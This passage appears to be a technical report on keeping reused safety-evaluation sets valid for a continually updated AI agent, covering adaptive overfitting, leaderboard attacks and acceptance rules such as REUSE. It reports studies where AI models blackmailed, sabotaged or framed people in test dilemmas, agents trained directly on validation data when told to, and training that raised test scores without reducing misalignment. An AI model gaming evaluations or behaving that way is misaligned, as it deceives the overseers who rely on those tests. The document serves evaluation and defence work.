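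This is adaptive overfitting. Each decision to keep or discard an update depends on the chance features of those 2,000 prompts, and the next checkpoint builds on that decision. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish it from two errors that would occur even with fresh prompts every week: picking the best of several candidates, and testing many times. A correction for the number of tests can handle both, but it assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the candidates being tested, and reuse breaks that assumption.

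### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much a determined person could extract from scores alone. Their setting is a machine-learning competition in which entrants predict n hidden yes-or-no labels and the organiser reports each entry's overall score. The attacker knows nothing about the subject and does the following:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score better than half.
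3. For each item, give the answer that most of the kept lists give.

A list of random guesses is right half the time on average, with a standard error of 1/(2√n), or 1.1 percentage points for 2,000 items. The kept lists are the lucky ones, and they average about 50.9%. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), which calls the attack "overfitting by ensembling", explains that the vote amplifies this small advantage. On any one item, each kept list is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. As more lists vote, that shared lean grows faster than the random disagreement between them. With about k/2 lists kept, the final score is roughly

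Φ( 0.56 √(k/n) ) ≈ 1/2 + 0.23 √(k/n)

where the approximation on the right holds when k is much smaller than n. On new items the vote is still right only half the time, because it combines nothing but random guesses.

If the attacker had fixed all k lists in advance and simply reported the best, the earlier bound for the best of several checkpoints would apply. Here it comes to 1/2 + √( ln k / (2n) ), which grows far more slowly. For 2,000 items, the two strategies give approximately these scores:

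| Queries (k) | Best of k lists fixed in advance | Majority vote | Accuracy on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 200 | 53.1% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 53.6% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 53.8% | 71.4% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final entry scored well above chance on the leaderboard, but its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

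The first row of the table is fairly reassuring for a weekly programme. If developers see one number a week for 50 weeks, even a deliberate attack raises the score only about a point more than ordinary luck would. But a developer who tries 20 variants a week makes 1,000 queries in a year. Most developers also see much more than a total score. A developer who can see which of the 2,000 prompts failed gets 2,000 answers from a single query and doesn't need a voting strategy.

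### How many adaptive questions a set can answer

The worst-case bias of √(k/n) applies when the evaluator reports exact scores. Adding suitable random noise to each score reduces this bias to roughly k^(1/4)/√n, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). These expressions leave out constants, so they are best for comparing how fast the bias grows with the number of queries, k. Going from 20 queries to 2,000 multiplies the worst-case bias by 10 with exact scores and by about 3.2 with noise. For candidates fixed in advance, the factor is about 1.6.

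Under a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute, no efficient method can give usefully accurate answers to many more than n² adaptively chosen queries on a set of n prompts. For 2,000 prompts, that is on the order of four million queries, more than any weekly programme will make. The limit matters more for deciding how large a set should be. In the worst case, the set must grow in proportion to √k to answer k adaptive queries accurately, whereas growth in proportion to log k is enough if the queries don't depend on earlier answers.

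Blum and Hardt avoid this requirement by reporting only the best score so far, and only when it improves clearly. New records are rare, with about 11 expected among 32,768 random entries, so the leaderboard reveals little about the test set. They suggest this may be why ordinary researchers seldom overfit badly, since many use a test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best.

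That protection weakens when a test has several scores, as the agent's does. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that an entry can then be the best at something without being the best overall, and each such entry reveals more about the test set. They prove that if users can weight the criteria as they like, the √k requirement returns even if the number of criteria grows only like log k.

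They also adapted the majority-vote attack to four published benchmarks of language models. Each random entry was a rule for sending each question to one of two existing models. In one version, the attacker saw an entry's overall score only if it set a record. In the other, the attacker saw an entry's scores on every task unless an earlier entry had scored at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one.

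| Average over four benchmarks | Overall records only | Scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of the gap between reused and held-out scores | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Attacks that came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones | 49% | 95% |

These attacks were designed solely to exploit the feedback, and they used 2,048 entries on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

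### How large the effect is in practice

For years, the evidence suggested that reusing a test set did little harm. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, describe two studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old set mostly carried over to the new one. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting. Blum and Hardt had earlier found the same in one Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable entries, where the leading entries did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones.

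People ran those experiments at human speed, whereas Sun and colleagues tested an automated loop. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover, so the loop could score up to 1,600 candidates on one evaluation set of 2,000 items. Under the simplest rule, the loop adopted the highest-scoring candidate if it beat the current program. The true improvement by the end was 7.0 points, and the measured improvement was about 0.4 points higher. With 10,000 items, this excess fell to 0.15 points. By comparison, the majority-vote attack could have raised the measured score by about 19 points with 1,600 queries on 2,000 random labels.

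The individual decisions were much less reliable than the final score. Under that rule, 75 of about 390 adopted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out items, and the share reached 20.7% under the worst rule. Not all of these errors came from adaptation, and in this experiment picking winners and frequent testing probably did more damage. A plain Bonferroni correction, which makes no allowance for reuse, adopted no false improvements at either size, although with 2,000 items it also missed most of the real ones.

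#### Strategies that fit in a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues suggest that the results are mild because a good strategy is usually short. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but end up with a brief recipe, such as a familiar type of network with particular settings. There are only so many brief recipes, which limits how closely any of them can fit the chance features of a test set.

They tested this with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus. One agent, the explorer, tried to improve a model over up to several hundred rounds and saw its validation score after each one. A second agent condensed the explorer's best strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third, the reproducer, received only that prompt and the training data. If the explorer's gains had come from quirks of the validation set, the reproducer should have failed to reproduce them.

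The eight datasets covered census records, synthetic gene data, sentence sentiment, two image-classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and human preferences between chatbot answers. The explorers' validation and held-out scores stayed close together on all eight. With 32 tokens, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On the six datasets where Bertran and colleagues tried a blank prompt, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the words did convey information. The explorers did equally well in another run in which they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best.

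The mathematics behind this is less reassuring than the experiment. If a prompt has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of size V, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between the reproducer's validation score and its true performance is no more than

√( [ (B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ) ] / (2n) )

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 5,000 items and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a gap of about 20 points. It is very loose because it treats every string of 32 tokens, including gibberish, as equally likely. It also covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. So the theory doesn't guarantee the small gaps that Bertran and colleagues observed.

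They then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorers to maximise the validation score by any means and let them read the validation examples. For some tasks they also shrank the set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out result, typically because the agents had trained on the validation examples directly. This advantage disappeared when a reproducer worked from a 128-token prompt. Failure to reproduce flagged all 38 of those checkpoints, along with 6 of the other 64.

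This detects blatant cheating well, but Bertran and colleagues deliberately made the exploitation easy. A slow drift like the one in the file-deletion example would be harder to spot. Their 10% cut-off would also miss many changes that matter in a safety test.

#### An agent tuned on twelve tasks

A month later, *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) reported a less reassuring result. The researchers took an agent running on GPT-5.5 and applied methods that automatically rewrite its instructions or code. Each method could make 200 runs on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. The researchers then added ten new tasks.

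GEPA, a method that rewrites the prompt using records of earlier runs, raised the pass rate on the 12 tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. On all 22 tasks, however, the pass rate fell from 56.8% to 54.5%.

Those percentages rest on very few runs. With two trials per task, GEPA raised the number of passes on the old tasks from 15 to 17 out of 24. On the new tasks, the totals imply 7 passes out of 20, against 10 for the original agent, a difference of about one standard error. Wang and colleagues also work for the company whose method came out best. The prompt itself is stronger evidence. It had grown from 5 lines to 103 and contained lessons for three of the 12 tasks by name, with exact file paths and the error messages to avoid. Those lessons could not fit into 32 tokens and would be of little use on other tasks.

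The two studies are compatible. In Bertran and colleagues' study, the explorers received one score per attempt on sets of thousands of items, while GEPA received a record of what had happened on each of 12 tasks. Another method in the second study, Meta Harness, made general repairs to the agent's code, and its agent passed 68.2% of the time on the 22 tasks. Detailed feedback from a small set therefore makes overfitting easy but not inevitable.

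### Why safety tests may be more exposed

Most of the reassuring evidence concerns accuracy on large benchmarks. Safety tests are often much smaller, and chance variation is larger relative to the rates they measure. With 2,000 items, the standard error is under 5% of a 20% error rate, but 16% of a 2% file-deletion rate. All the useful information also comes from the few prompts that fail. A developer can easily read 40 transcripts in which the model deleted files, whereas studying thousands of misclassified images one at a time is impractical.

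ImageNet's 1,000 classes also protect it. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* finds that having many classes limits how far an attacker can inflate a score. A safety test may lack this protection if it has only two possible outcomes, such as whether or not the agent deleted a file.

The largest difference is what happens after a failure. The obvious way to stop an agent from deleting files is to train it on the cases where it did. Suppose the training fixes the agent's behaviour on the 40 failing prompts and changes nothing else. The next test, reusing the same prompts, shows no failures in 2,000 trials. An ordinary calculation would put the true failure rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence, even though it is still close to 2%.

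Developers avoid training on the test prompts themselves, so they write similar ones. In May, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined this practice in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that didn't misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3% instead of 15%.

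Training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which place a model in a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Training instead on conversations in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas improved the test score just as much, with about a tenth of the text or less. These conversations looked much less like the test, and the resulting model did better in the audits.

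The problem affected a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on the artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from that training.

This failure differs from overfitting to particular prompts, and new prompts of the same kind won't reveal it. The training scenarios already differed from the test scenarios, yet the test score improved because the model had learned how to behave in that type of story.

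Repeated tuning against safety tests can still produce real improvements. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents search for ways to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods that Chen and colleagues chose from the top scorers also did better in almost all of their conversational audits.

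The agents in that study worked under restrictions that many development teams don't have. They never saw a test example, and a monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data. The variety of tests also mattered, because tuning on only one benchmark gave gains that did not generalise. The winning score was the best of roughly 150 and therefore somewhat inflated, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. According to Anthropic's summary, the audits only approximate real misbehaviour, and nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The lack of such a test is a serious gap for an agent that never stops learning.

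### Signs of overfitting

The most direct check is to run the current checkpoint on fresh prompts from the same source. In the file-deletion example, after 50 weeks the agent fails on about 20 of the old prompts and would fail on about 40 of 2,000 new ones, a gap of 2.6 standard errors. After ten weeks the counts are 30 and 40, a gap of only 1.2 standard errors. Even an unlimited supply of fresh prompts would raise the ten-week gap only to about 1.8 standard errors, because the score on the old set has its own sampling error.

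A lower score on the new prompts can also mean that they are harder, which may explain the drop in scores on the rebuilt ImageNet. To check, the evaluator can compare the latest checkpoint's scores on both sets with those of the original checkpoint, which predates every decision based on the old prompts. If both checkpoints score lower on the new set by the same amount, the new set is probably harder. If the latest checkpoint beats the original on the old prompts but not on the new ones, the improvement is probably an artefact of reuse.

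Gains confined to old items can also appear within a set that has grown over time, as they did for GEPA. In such a set, the evaluator should compare whole groups of items, not just the prompts that failed last time, because some of those will pass on the next run by luck. In the file-deletion example, about 30% of the failed prompts pass after each update, even though the agent is no safer.

A gain that doesn't reproduce is another warning sign. Following Bertran and colleagues, a developer can describe an update in a few dozen words and ask a person or agent who has seen none of the test results to carry it out again from the earlier checkpoint. If the second version does clearly worse on the old prompts, the first was probably fitted to them to some extent. The check requires an extra training run and a full test, and it can miss this overfitting when the behaviour is rare. If most of the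 40 deletions happen while the agent is clearing out build folders, "ask before emptying a build folder" is a short instruction that anyone can reproduce, but it would remove most of the failures on the test and perhaps very few of those that users experience.

None of these checks would have exposed the problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because its training carried over to new scenarios of the same type. Detecting that problem requires a test of the same behaviour that is built differently, by people who keep its results from whoever chooses the training data. For file deletion, the test could be a set of long, ordinary work sessions in which deleting something is only one of many possible mistakes. If the usual score keeps improving and the score on this second test does not, the agent has probably learned to do well on the usual test without getting better at the behaviour it is meant to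 measure.

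## Keeping a reused evaluation set valid, and knowing when to replace it

Drawing new prompts for every decision removes adaptive overfitting, because a checkpoint can't depend on prompts drawn after its training ended. At 2,000 new prompts a week for each of 20 behaviours, the agent's evaluators would need two million prompts a year. A language model could write them, but people would still have to check that they were realistic and scored correctly. Running both checkpoints on every new set would also double the trials. Most programmes therefore reuse their prompts, and limit adaptive overfitting by restricting what developers learn from each test.

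### Noisy answers and record scores

Thresholdout, an algorithm from 2015, hides exact scores behind random noise. It borrows from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member. IBM Research (2015) explains the connection: an analysis that is not too sensitive to any single record will also give statistically valid findings. For the agent, the procedure would go like this:

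1. The developer gets an open set of prompts to study freely, and the evaluator holds back a second set.
2. The evaluator compares each checkpoint's failure rates on the two sets.
3. If the gap is below a slightly randomised threshold, the developer receives the rate from the open set, which they could have worked out anyway.
4. If the gap is larger, the developer receives the held-back rate with noise added, and the evaluator deducts one from a fixed allowance of such answers. Once the allowance runs out, the evaluator has to replace the held-back set.

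The developer therefore learns about the held-back prompts mainly after overfitting to the open ones. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves that the guarantee holds however the developer uses the answers. But the guarantee requires a lot of data. Under one of the paper's bounds, the chance of an error of τ or more on a given query is at most 6e^(−τ²n) with n prompts, provided the noise is large enough. Keeping that chance below 5% for an error of one percentage point takes about 48,000 prompts. With 2,000 prompts, the bound keeps the chance below 5% only for errors of at least 4.9 points, which is more than twice the file-deletion rate.

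Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which publishes only record scores. If an entry beats the record by more than a chosen step, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old record. With k entries and n items, the worst-case error grows roughly as (log k / n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for exact scores. The advantage is large with thousands of entries but very small with 50. For 50 entries and 2,000 items, the paper's full bound allows an error of about 25 points even with the best choice of step.

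A more practical version sets the step to one paired standard error. In the file-deletion example that is about five prompts, so a checkpoint needs at least six fewer failures than the record holder. When Blum and Hardt adapted the majority-vote attack to exploit this version, the published score stayed within the range expected from chance alone. They describe the step as a heuristic, since it corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15 and doesn't correct for the number of entries.

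The Ladder suits a leaderboard better than a safety test. When a checkpoint gets worse, the Ladder repeats the previous best score, so a developer who relied on it would never see a regression.

### Counting the possible histories

The simplest feedback is a single bit, "accepted" or "rejected". Suppose the evaluator draws the prompts independently of the developer's data, random seeds and way of responding to results. The first checkpoint is then the same whatever the prompts turn out to be. The second can take two forms, one for each answer the developer might have received about the first, and the third can take four. Over T tests the number of possible comparisons is

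1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1

The developer will make only T of the possible comparisons, and nobody needs to know what the other checkpoints would have looked like. Each possible checkpoint is fixed without reference to the prompts, so an ordinary test of it is valid. If the evaluator divides the error budget α among all the possible comparisons, as in a Bonferroni correction, the chance of an error anywhere in the tree of comparisons is at most α. This bound covers the developer's actual path because that path is part of the tree.

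For 50 tests, the tree contains about 10¹⁵ comparisons, so splitting a 5% budget equally leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for each. Such a small share requires fewer prompts than one might expect, because the number a test needs grows only logarithmically as the share shrinks.

The count also shrinks if one of the two answers is rare. Bertran and colleagues used this in the run where their agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. If the developer makes at most T queries, the j-th improvement can come after at most N different histories, where

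N = C(T − 1, j − 1)

and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, which is why both numbers drop by one. The margin of error at the j-th improvement is

√( ln(2N/δⱼ) / (2n) )

where δⱼ is that improvement's share of the error budget. Bertran and colleagues' example has 5,000 items, 50 queries, at most seven improvements and a total budget of 5%. At the first improvement there is one possible history and the margin is 2.4 points. At the seventh there are about 14 million histories, but the margin has only grown to 4.7 points.

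With 2,000 prompts, those margins would be 3.8 and 7.4 points. These are worst-case margins, for a rate near 50%, and a sharper binomial version of the bound gives much smaller ones for rare behaviours. If the agent failed on 40 of the 2,000 prompts, the binomial version would put the upper limit on its true failure rate at about 3.2% at the first improvement and 4.8% at the seventh.

### REUSE

In September 2026, Sun and colleagues turned the counting argument into an acceptance rule called REUSE. It rests on two assumptions. The evaluation set must be a random sample from the real distribution of tasks, drawn independently of the starting system, the development data and the search procedure's own randomness. And the developer may learn about that set only through the decisions. In each round the developer proposes K candidates, and the evaluator does the following:

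1. Run a one-sided paired sign test of each candidate against the current version.
2. Compare the p-value with half of the round's error allowance. The other half pays for a lower bound on the size of the improvement.
3. Accept the passing candidate with the largest measured gain, or none, and report only that decision.

The allowance for each comparison in round t, after p acceptances, is

δ = α × [ 1 / (t(t+1)) ] × [ 1 / ((p+1)(p+2)) ] / [ C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

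The first two fractions spread the budget over rounds and over the number of earlier acceptances, and each adds up to one however long the programme runs. The last part divides what remains among the possible histories and the K candidates to test now. The p earlier acceptances could have happened in C(t−1, p) different sets of rounds, with K possible winners each time.

Sun and colleagues approximate the smallest improvement that the test can reliably detect as

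√( 2d × ln(2/δ) / n )

where d is the share of prompts on which the two versions' results differ. For 2,000 prompts, one candidate per round and a 5% budget, it works out as follows:

| | Round 1, nothing accepted yet | Round 50, five accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible histories** | 1 | 1,906,884 |
| **Error allowance δ** | 0.0125 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| **Detectable improvement if 10% of prompts differ** | 2.3 points | 5.5 points |
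| **Detectable improvement if 1.25% differ** | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |

True improvements pass reliably only when the evaluation set is very large. With 2,000 prompts, a true improvement of the size shown for 10% disagreement has roughly a 70% chance of passing.

The bottom row is close to the file-deletion example, and the approximation is too optimistic there. By round 50, passing the sign test requires at least 43 prompts on which the checkpoints' results differ, all in the new checkpoint's favour, but only about 25 would differ. Even an update that stopped the agent deleting files altogether would fail. A rule like this suits common outcomes, such as success on a task, much better than rare failures.

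Thresholds for passing have to rise somewhat over time. Sun and colleagues describe a developer who sees only whether each candidate passes, and who attaches a random, useless quirk to each small but real improvement. By chance, the evaluation set favours some quirks, and the candidates with those quirks pass. After enough acceptances, the developer combines the favoured quirks into one candidate with no real improvement, and it passes too. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, such an attack almost always succeeds unless the thresholds rise about as fast as those of REUSE.

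#### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on the automated loop that classified forest cover and ran each acceptance rule 30 times at each set size. An acceptance counts as false if the change brought no gain on separate examples.

| Acceptance rule | Accepted (2,000 items) | False | True gain, points | Accepted (10,000 items) | False | True gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
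| Highest score wins | 390 | 75 | 7.04 | 426 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Same, building on any of the top four versions | 429 | 89 | 6.72 | 410 | 59 | 6.85 |
| Separate 5% test of each candidate, as in PACE | 193 | 4 | 6.45 | 243 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni over 1,600 tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 194 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 177 | 0 | 7.19 |
| REUSE, testing every round | 30 | 0 | not given | 100 | 0 | not given |

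With 2,000 items, plain Bonferroni missed two-thirds of the available improvement, and REUSE missed almost none. In the main experiment, REUSE first screened changes on 20,000 development examples and sent only the promising ones to the evaluation set. In ten later runs with the same settings, it used the evaluation set about four times in 200 rounds. When Sun and colleagues made it test a candidate every round, it accepted fewer changes than Bonferroni at both sizes (last row). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from screening on open data and using the protected set rarely, rather than from the error formula, and any developer can do both with whichever formula they choose.

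REUSE also keeps a running total of proven improvement by adding up the lower bounds from each acceptance. With 2,000 items, this total averaged only 0.9 points, when the true gain was about 7. A single comparison between the final and starting versions proved a gain of 3.1 points, because it subtracts one margin of error instead of several. This is another reason to keep comparing with the original checkpoint.

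### Spending the budget on likely histories

An equal split assigns most of the budget to histories that will never happen. Feng, Pennello and colleagues looked for a better split in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), which deals with medical software, where a new test set can be very expensive. Their procedures also report only "approved" or "not approved". When an update passes a test, that test's share of the budget goes to the tests that follow the approval, much as Holm's method relaxes its threshold after each rejection.

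One refinement uses the fact that successive models make mostly the same errors on the test set. In another, the developer writes down in advance exactly how they would update the model if they never saw a result. The evaluator tests these hypothetical models too, but keeps the results secret. The closer the real updates stay to the plan, the smaller the correction. A developer who followed the plan exactly would need a correction for about T tests instead of 2^T.

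In the first of two simulations, a developer tried to overfit a test set of 100 cases with 50 proposals, starting from a model that was already the best possible. Testing each proposal at the 10% level approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, these approvals implied a gain of at least 0.02 in AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect), while the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the error rate at 10%. In the second simulation, an honest developer proposed up to 15 updates and tested them on 800 cases. Plain Bonferroni approved two on average, recycling the budget raised this to 4.5, and the refinements reached 5 and 5.5. The procedures ranked the same way when the team predicted dangerously low blood pressure in intensive-care patients, though the differences were smaller.

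These procedures require only a valid p-value, so they work for non-inferiority tests as well as tests of improvement. This matters for the agent because most of its weekly updates should pass. The evaluator can put most of the budget on histories with few rejections, just as REUSE favours histories with few acceptances.

### Test sets that wear out

The other way to limit the number of histories is to stop using the set before they multiply. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a software tool that does this. The user specifies a condition, such as "the new model is at least two points more accurate than the old one", along with an error tolerance, a reliability and a number of tests. The tool then calculates how many labelled examples the set needs. After the specified number of tests, an alarm signals that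 a new set is needed, and the developers receive the old one for their own use.

For 32 tests of whether a model's accuracy exceeds 80%, with a tolerance of 5 points and 99.99% reliability, the estimator requires 6,279 examples if developers see whether each test passes. A tolerance of one point raises this to about 157,000. Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable for many users, at two seconds per label. An agent's transcript might take a minute to grade, so grading even 6,279 of them would take over 100 hours.

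The tool has a mode that needs fewer examples, which replaces the set as soon as the answer changes. If a developer keeps failing the test, for example, the first pass triggers a replacement. Until then the developer has heard only "fail", so each round has only one possible history, and the set needs only 2,536 examples. For the agent, the evaluator would instead replace the set after the first rejection.

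The saving is considerable. Take the non-inferiority test for file deletion, with a tolerance of half a point, a 5% error budget for up to 50 tests, and a 90% chance that an unchanged agent passes each one:

| Policy | Prompts per set | Sets per year | Trials per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| New set every week | 9,600 | 50 | 19,000 |
| One set all year, equal split over all histories | 46,000 | 1 | 46,000 |
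| Same set until the first rejection | 9,600 | about 6 | 9,600 |

Using one set all year saves prompts but more than doubles the trials, so it makes sense only when prompts are scarce and extra trials are easy to run. Replacing the set after each rejection requires fairly few prompts and trials, though the current checkpoint also has to run once on each new set. The 5% applies to each set, so an evaluator who wants 5% for the whole year also has to divide it among the sets.

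### Choosing and judging on different prompts

*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of choosing the best of many candidates and judging it on the same data. It divides the labelled data into three parts, picks the best candidate on two, scores it on the third, and repeats until each part has been used for scoring. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times and accepts an update only if the 5th percentile of the gain exceeds half a point.

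Sunaryono tried this on five collections of tasks, including 12 clinical tasks. Under a rule that accepted any positive gain, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates brought no improvement on separate data. BRIDGE cut that share to at most 1.7%. The mistakes were concentrated among small gains. Of the updates that looked better by half a point or less, 38% to 64% were no improvement.

A developer with several candidate checkpoints in the same week could use this method, but it wouldn't keep the 2,000 prompts valid from one week to the next, because BRIDGE evaluates one decision at a time and doesn't adjust for what earlier decisions revealed. Sunaryono also calls the 5th percentile a decision score instead of a confidence bound, because the resampling doesn't repeat the choice of candidate.

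*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) covers a whole sequence of updates, using e-values to limit the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptable. Its proof assumes that an unacceptable update's results look better than they should by at most a set amount, β. Someone has to choose β, and the guarantee no longer holds if reuse has inflated the scores by more than that. Limiting feedback to single decisions avoids the need to guess β.

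### When the guarantees fail

The counting argument fails if anything besides the decisions passes from the evaluation set to the developer or the agent. For example, if an agent learns from its work and its memory or training data includes transcripts from the weekly test, the next checkpoint has already been exposed to the prompts. Freezing the weights during the test doesn't help if a later training job uses the logs. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of their agents' workspace and let the agents reach them only through a scoring program, which is safer than telling an agent not to look at them.

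Staff who read the failures do just as much damage. A year of weekly accept-or-reject decisions has about 10¹⁵ possible histories, while a list of which 40 prompts out of 2,000 failed has about 10⁸⁴ possible values, and reading the transcripts reveals still more. Informal remarks also add information. If evaluators might say "rejected, but only just" in any week, each week has three possible answers, and the number of histories over T weeks grows as 3^T instead of 2^T.

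The set may also have been compromised from the start. Evaluators often collect prompts on which the current agent fails, because those seem the most useful. Such a set depends on the starting checkpoint, which violates the first assumption of REUSE. Some of the failures will also disappear at the next test by chance alone.

Even a perfectly protected test set measures performance only on the distribution it came from. If users start giving the agent access to shared company drives, a test built from personal folders will still be valid only for personal folders. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can't detect this kind of change. Keeping the test secret also doesn't help when developers train on scenarios like those in the test, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

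### A rule for retiring and replacing prompts

The evaluator should start with a large bank of prompts from one source and divide it at random into working sets, a sealed set and an open set for developers. Random division makes the sets equally hard on average, so replacing one with another doesn't systematically shift the scores. Prompts that need human labels can stay unlabelled until their set is used.

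For the agent, a reasonable rule is to retire a behaviour's working set after 13 weeks, or earlier if any of these things happens:

- an update fails the test for that behaviour;
- anyone involved in training sees its prompts, item-level results or transcripts;
- its prompts or results enter the agent's memory or training data;
- a sample of current work shows that users' tasks no longer resemble it.

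The first condition keeps the number of histories at one, so the ordinary 5% test of each update remains valid. It requires few extra sets if the tolerance is a full point. An unchanged agent then passes each test 99% of the time, and if every behaviour resembled file deletion, about nine of the year's 1,000 tests would fail by chance. Replacing sets after these failures and every quarter would take about 89 sets and 178,000 prompts a year, compared with two million prompts if every test used a new set. The developers can have each retired set, so they can study the failures that caused a rejection.

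The evaluator has to replace the whole set at once. If the evaluator replaced only the 40 prompts that failed, and the agent treated the other 1,960 as before, the next test would show about one failure instead of 40. An evaluator who prefers to replace prompts gradually should choose them at random or by age, never by result, and should still discard the entire set after a leak.

Old and new sets should overlap for one update. The original checkpoint, the current one and the proposed one are all run on both sets, and the decision is based on the new set's results. The overlap shows whether the agent's progress since the original is as large on the new prompts as on the old ones. A longer overlap would add checkpoints but no prompts, so it would do little to reduce the error from the choice of prompts. Each overlap takes about 6,000 extra trials per behaviour. Replacing all 20 sets quarterly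 therefore takes 480,000 extra trials a year, nearly a quarter of the trial budget, so less serious behaviours might keep their sets for six months.

The sealed set is for comparing the model with the original checkpoint. Machine-learning competitions have long done something similar. Blum and Hardt describe how Kaggle shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data and uses the rest only for the final ranking. Four uses a year, with one bit reported each time, create at most 15 possible comparisons, so an overall false-positive rate of 5% allows a significance level of 0.0033 for each. At that level, an unpaired test on 2,000 prompts still has about 84% power to detect a rise in file deletions from 2% to 4%. The people who run the sealed set should not choose the training data. If the set reveals a problem, someone will have to read the failures to find out why. The set is then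 open, and the evaluator needs to seal another.

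## Testing for rare dangerous behaviour with a limited number of trials

With 2,000 trials, a rise in file deletions from 2% to 4% is easy to detect. Some behaviours would be unacceptable at a rate hundreds of times lower. Suppose one of the 20 behaviours is publishing a user's password, and the agent does it once in 10,000 tasks. If users give it 10,000 such tasks a week, about one password leaks every week. The weekly test has only an 18% chance of showing the behaviour at all:

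1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2,000 ≈ 0.18

Comparing checkpoints doesn't help at this failure rate. The exact paired test needs at least five prompts that changed for the worse (15 after the yearly correction), and 2,000 trials would produce 0.2 failures on average. For a behaviour this rare, a single failure has to be enough to raise an alarm. Most weeks will have no failures, so evaluators need to know how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

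### What zero failures show

If the behaviour rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced a failure more than 95% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

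The agent's evaluators have 100,000 trials a year for each behaviour. What a clean year shows depends on how they spread those trials:

| Use of 100,000 clean trials | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| All on one checkpoint | 0.003% |
| 2,000 on each of 50 checkpoints, each limit taken alone | 0.15% |
| 2,000 on each of 50 checkpoints, all 50 limits holding together | 0.35% |

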